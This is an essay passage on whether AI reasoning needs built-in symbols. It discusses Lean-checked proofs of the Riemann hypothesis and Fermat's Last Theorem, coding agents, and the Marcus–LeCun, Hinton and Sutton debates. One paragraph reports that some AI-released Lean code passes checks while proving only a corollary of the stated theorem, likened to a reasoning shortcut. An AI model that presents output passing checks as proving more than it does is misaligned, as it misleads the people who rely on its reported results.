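Developers have nevertheless kept using Lean, and the Socrates syllogism shows how it divides the work with a network. Call the premise "man(Socrates)" *fact*, and call the premise "for every x, if man(x) then mortal(x)" *rule*. In Lean, the whole proof can then be

`rule Socrates fact`

Applying *rule* to Socrates replaces x with his name, and applying the result to *fact* gives "mortal(Socrates)". The checker confirms that every piece has the form the next step requires. It would reject `rule Plato fact` because the rule for Plato requires the premise "man(Plato)".

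The checker tests only the text, so a result it accepts is certain even if the network produced the proof by guessing or by imitating a similar one. The checker also doesn't need to provide a useful gradient, because its verdict can serve as a reward.

Checking matters most in long proofs. If a proof has 1.5 million parts and a network gets each one right 99.9% of the time, the chance of a flawless proof is about 1 in 10^650. With a checker, the network has to redo only about 1,500 parts. The same calculation explained the failures on long Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but here the checker catches each mistake before the network builds on it.

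### The proofs of 2026

The example is hardly exaggerated. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, specifies where a certain function equals zero, and the locations of those zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean with no ordinary paper. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that an independent checker went through the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the main results depend on and found no errors.

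Claude is a product of learning, but people wrote the checkers and most of what the proof assumes from its first line. The proof builds on Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that a large community has developed over years. Alpöge also contributed to the result. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report in *Quanta Magazine* that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

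A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that a^n + b^n never equals c^n when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement, but they might miss a mistake that made a statement too easy to prove.

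Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof, including two that have been proved unable to accept an invalid proof.

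OpenAI's October release consisted of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% with Lean code. OpenAI later withdrew three papers, none with Lean code, over a sign error. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said the code covered everything. The gap resembles a reasoning shortcut, because code can pass every check without proving what readers assume it proves.

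The release also shows that the model could write research papers without a proof checker approving the final text, since more than half of them had no Lean code. People had less assurance that the proofs in those papers were correct, but the model still produced them without the symbolic checker.

Removing the human part has a similar drawback. Xena describes a formal proof, by a system from the company Axiom, of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry. The statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote, and the post's writer had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. Human readers also have trouble with the Riemann proof. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Rubinstein's own 265-page guide still leaves thirteen steps unproved. A shortened Lean version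 of 76,000 lines followed within days, so most of the original length wasn't essential.

### Agents that organise and run their own work

Structure can also help organise a large project. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, writing 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly uses tools and reads the results. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after the researchers switched to the platform Prove2Me, which keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies so that agents can see what to prove next.

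The graph is discrete and explicit, and humans designed it, which counts against the strongest form of claim 4. But it contains no advice on how to prove anything, and the agents filled it in themselves. People used to do this organising by hand. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an earlier version of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, completes many complex steps in Lean but still needs a human "project manager".

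Coding agents divide the work much as Lean-based systems do. A model writes a program, an ordinary computer runs it, and the model reads the output. To average a list of numbers, for example, the model might write "total divided by length", run a test with an empty list and get a division-by-zero error. It would then add a line for that case and run the test again. The computer carries out the logic exactly, but the model chooses what to write, what to test and how to interpret an error. *A Technical Analysis for AI/ML Practitioners* cites an estimate from Anthropic's engineers that checking results in this way improves the final quality two- to threefold.

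A passing test is weaker evidence than an accepted proof, because testing a program on three lists shows only that it works for those lists, while a proof can cover every list. But tests are available for far more tasks, and mathematical agents use them too. According to Anthropic, a research version of Claude earlier in 2026 raised the proportion of the Riemann zeta function's zeros known to satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. It wrote hundreds of small programs to explore ideas, most of which failed.

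In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus argues that Claude Code owes its success to being neurosymbolic rather than to scaling. His evidence is leaked source code, which includes a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points and conditions nested up to 12 levels deep. He considers this classical symbolic AI and a "massive vindication" of his views.

The file is weak evidence for that conclusion. Payroll software also contains hundreds of conditions, and counting the ones in this file doesn't show which of them help the agent reason. A better test keeps the surrounding program fixed and changes the model. The developers of SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, have done this with an agent of about 100 lines that gives the model only a command line. GPT-4o, from 2024, fixed about 22% of the bugs, and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, fixed about 74%. Some of the bugs may have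 been in the models' training data, but most of the improvement must have come from the models, because the symbolic part was the same. But neither model could have run a test without the command line, so Marcus is right that symbolic tools are an important part of the system.

### What Marcus and LeCun disagree about

Marcus and LeCun argued about built-in structure in the magazine *Noema* in 2022. In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, Browning and LeCun accept that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols, but deny that people have to build this ability in. In their view, symbols are mainly a cultural invention for communicating and coordinating, and a network can learn to use them from examples, as people do. They expect a hand-written module for symbols would force all reasoning through an unnecessary bottleneck.

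Marcus, in *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, replied that his critics confused how a system develops with how it works. He counts any system that ends up using both a neural network and symbols as a hybrid, even if it learned the symbols. He grants that symbol manipulation "of course" could be learned, but claims that either this ability or something that makes it learnable must be present from the start.

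Nobody disputes that last point in general. A network with no architecture and no learning rule can't learn anything, and LeCun's own convolutional networks build in an assumption about images. Marcus uses them as an example of how a little built-in structure makes learning more efficient. LeCun's 2022 design for an intelligent agent also has six built-in modules and a hard-wired measure of discomfort, and Marcus asks why LeCun rules out built-in symbols in particular. Browning and LeCun argue from the record of hybrids, which had been around since the 1980s and had often done much worse than plain neural networks. They give no argument that would exclude built-in symbols in principle.

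Marcus also cites a 1999 experiment in which he and his colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ga" (ABA). The infants then listened longer to new syllables in a different pattern, such as "wo fe fe" (ABB), than to new syllables in the familiar one. Yang and colleagues used the same two patterns with Llama3-70B. Li and Webb's small networks could learn such patterns without built-in variables if the training data were varied enough, so this behaviour doesn't require an innate symbol system. But infants have far less experience with sequences than those networks, so their efficiency may still be evidence for some innate structure.

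In 2022, Marcus distinguished systems that have symbol manipulation from the start, systems that can acquire it, and systems that can't acquire it reliably. He put the deep learning systems of the time in the third group, noting that Minerva, a large language model for mathematics, still struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. The Olympiad results and the variable-like mechanisms inside Llama are good reasons to move current models towards the second group, though not entirely into it, because models without tools still lose accuracy on long exact calculations. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus also point out that large models still struggle to reason reliably with symbols, and argue that AI needs more than scaling.

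AlphaProof may have faced the bottleneck that Browning and LeCun predicted, because it had to express every step in Lean. Later systems avoid it because the model can think in ordinary language and use the checker when it helps. Anthropic observes that Claude also seems to test its hypotheses with partial Lean proofs, so the checker can help it find a proof as well as verify one.

Part of the dispute is about the word "hybrid". Browning and LeCun dismiss as "semantics" the question of whether the code needed to run a network makes it a hybrid. They reserve the term for systems with a symbolic component that has no useful gradient, and by that definition a language model with Lean is a hybrid. Marcus's definition is broad enough to cover nearly every agent in use. The success of these agents therefore supports his prediction that people would combine the two kinds of system, but it is little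 evidence of how much structure a network needs in order to learn.

### Hinton on language and Sutton on search

Hinton has become more confident that networks need no built-in rules of language. In his interview with Mounk, he points out that large language models start with no knowledge of language and end up knowing grammar extremely well. He also argues that they do more than repeat common phrases. A table of phrases is enough to predict "chips" after "fish and". But if the text is a question, the next word is the start of the answer, and a system can't predict it well without understanding the question.

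Hinton's point about grammar is right for the models, since nobody gave them a list of grammatical rules. But a transformer's structure does help it learn. It applies the same weights at every position in a text, so what it learns about a word in one place is available in others, much as the four-weight network learned to swap any two people from one example. Hinton also concludes that Chomsky was wrong that language requires innate knowledge, but his own figures weaken this argument. He says large models learn from trillions of examples, while a person lives for only about two billion seconds. The models' success doesn't show that children, who encounter far less language, can learn grammar without innate help.

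He no longer treats explicit reasoning as a distraction. He thinks symbolic AI was wrong to start with deliberate reasoning, which should come after perception and intuition. He expects reasoning to supply new training data, especially in closed worlds such as games and mathematics, where a system can test its own conjectures. The game programs and AlphaProof fit this well, but in both cases people wrote the testing programs by hand.

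Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes a broader argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that attempts to build human insight into AI have repeatedly lost to search and learning, two general methods that can use more computing power. In chess, for example, many researchers wanted programs to use human strategic understanding, but Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions. According to *Scientific American*, Sutton told *Nature* in 2025 that the lesson still applies and that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

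The case histories mostly support Sutton's essay. Game-playing programs eventually did without human games, board symmetries and formulas for judging positions, and in AlphaGeometry, learned suggestions beat hand-written ones. But search is one of the essay's two winning methods, and searching through possible moves is as discrete as the operations of symbolic AI. Deep Blue also evaluated positions largely by criteria that its designers and some grandmasters had chosen. The essay therefore supports LeCun's objection to hand-written knowledge like MYCIN's, but not his objection to discrete operations.

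Proof checkers fit the lesson if one separates advice about finding proofs from definitions of what counts as a proof. Lean's rules are definitions, like the chess rule for checkmate, and contain no human insight into how to find a proof. More computing power makes them more useful. Mathlib fits less well, because it contains mathematical knowledge that people wrote out in symbols, and both the Riemann proof and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depend on it. Mathlib may be a temporary exception, because the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem alone is more than five times its size.

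### Whether a tool is part of the reasoner

Much of the argument depends on what counts as part of the reasoner. Marcus counts a call to a program as symbolic AI doing part of the reasoning. But an accountant who uses a calculator doesn't have one in her brain, and her accurate sums aren't evidence that arithmetic is innate. Browning and LeCun's account of symbols leads us to expect a reasoner to rely on external symbolic tools, because it treats inner symbolic thought as derived from external practices such as written mathematics.

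The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that external things can be part of a mind. In their example, a man with memory loss relies on a notebook as readily as other people do on their memories, so they count the notebook as part of his memory. By that standard, the proof checker Lean is part of an agent that consults it at every step, but not part of a model that writes a proof and has it checked months later.

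Testing a model without its tools is more informative for claim 4. Without tools, language models solved five Olympiad problems, but the models that Koplow and colleagues tested failed on long exact calculations that even small models handled with a program. So a network can do a good deal of logical reasoning by itself, but it still depends on an external computer to execute many steps reliably.

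Removing a symbolic tool after training doesn't remove what the model learned from it. Marra and colleagues point out that frontier models depend on solvers and proof checkers during training as well as in use. A model that has practised on a million problems, with a checker marking each answer, may reason better even without the checker, just as the chess transformer plays without search after learning from Stockfish. An experiment could measure this contribution by training one copy of a model with rewards from checkers and program tests, and another only on text and human judgements, then comparing the two without tools. If the second copy did as well as the first, the symbolic machinery would be a convenience, but if it did much worse, learning to reason by gradient descent would have relied on discrete rules that people wrote.
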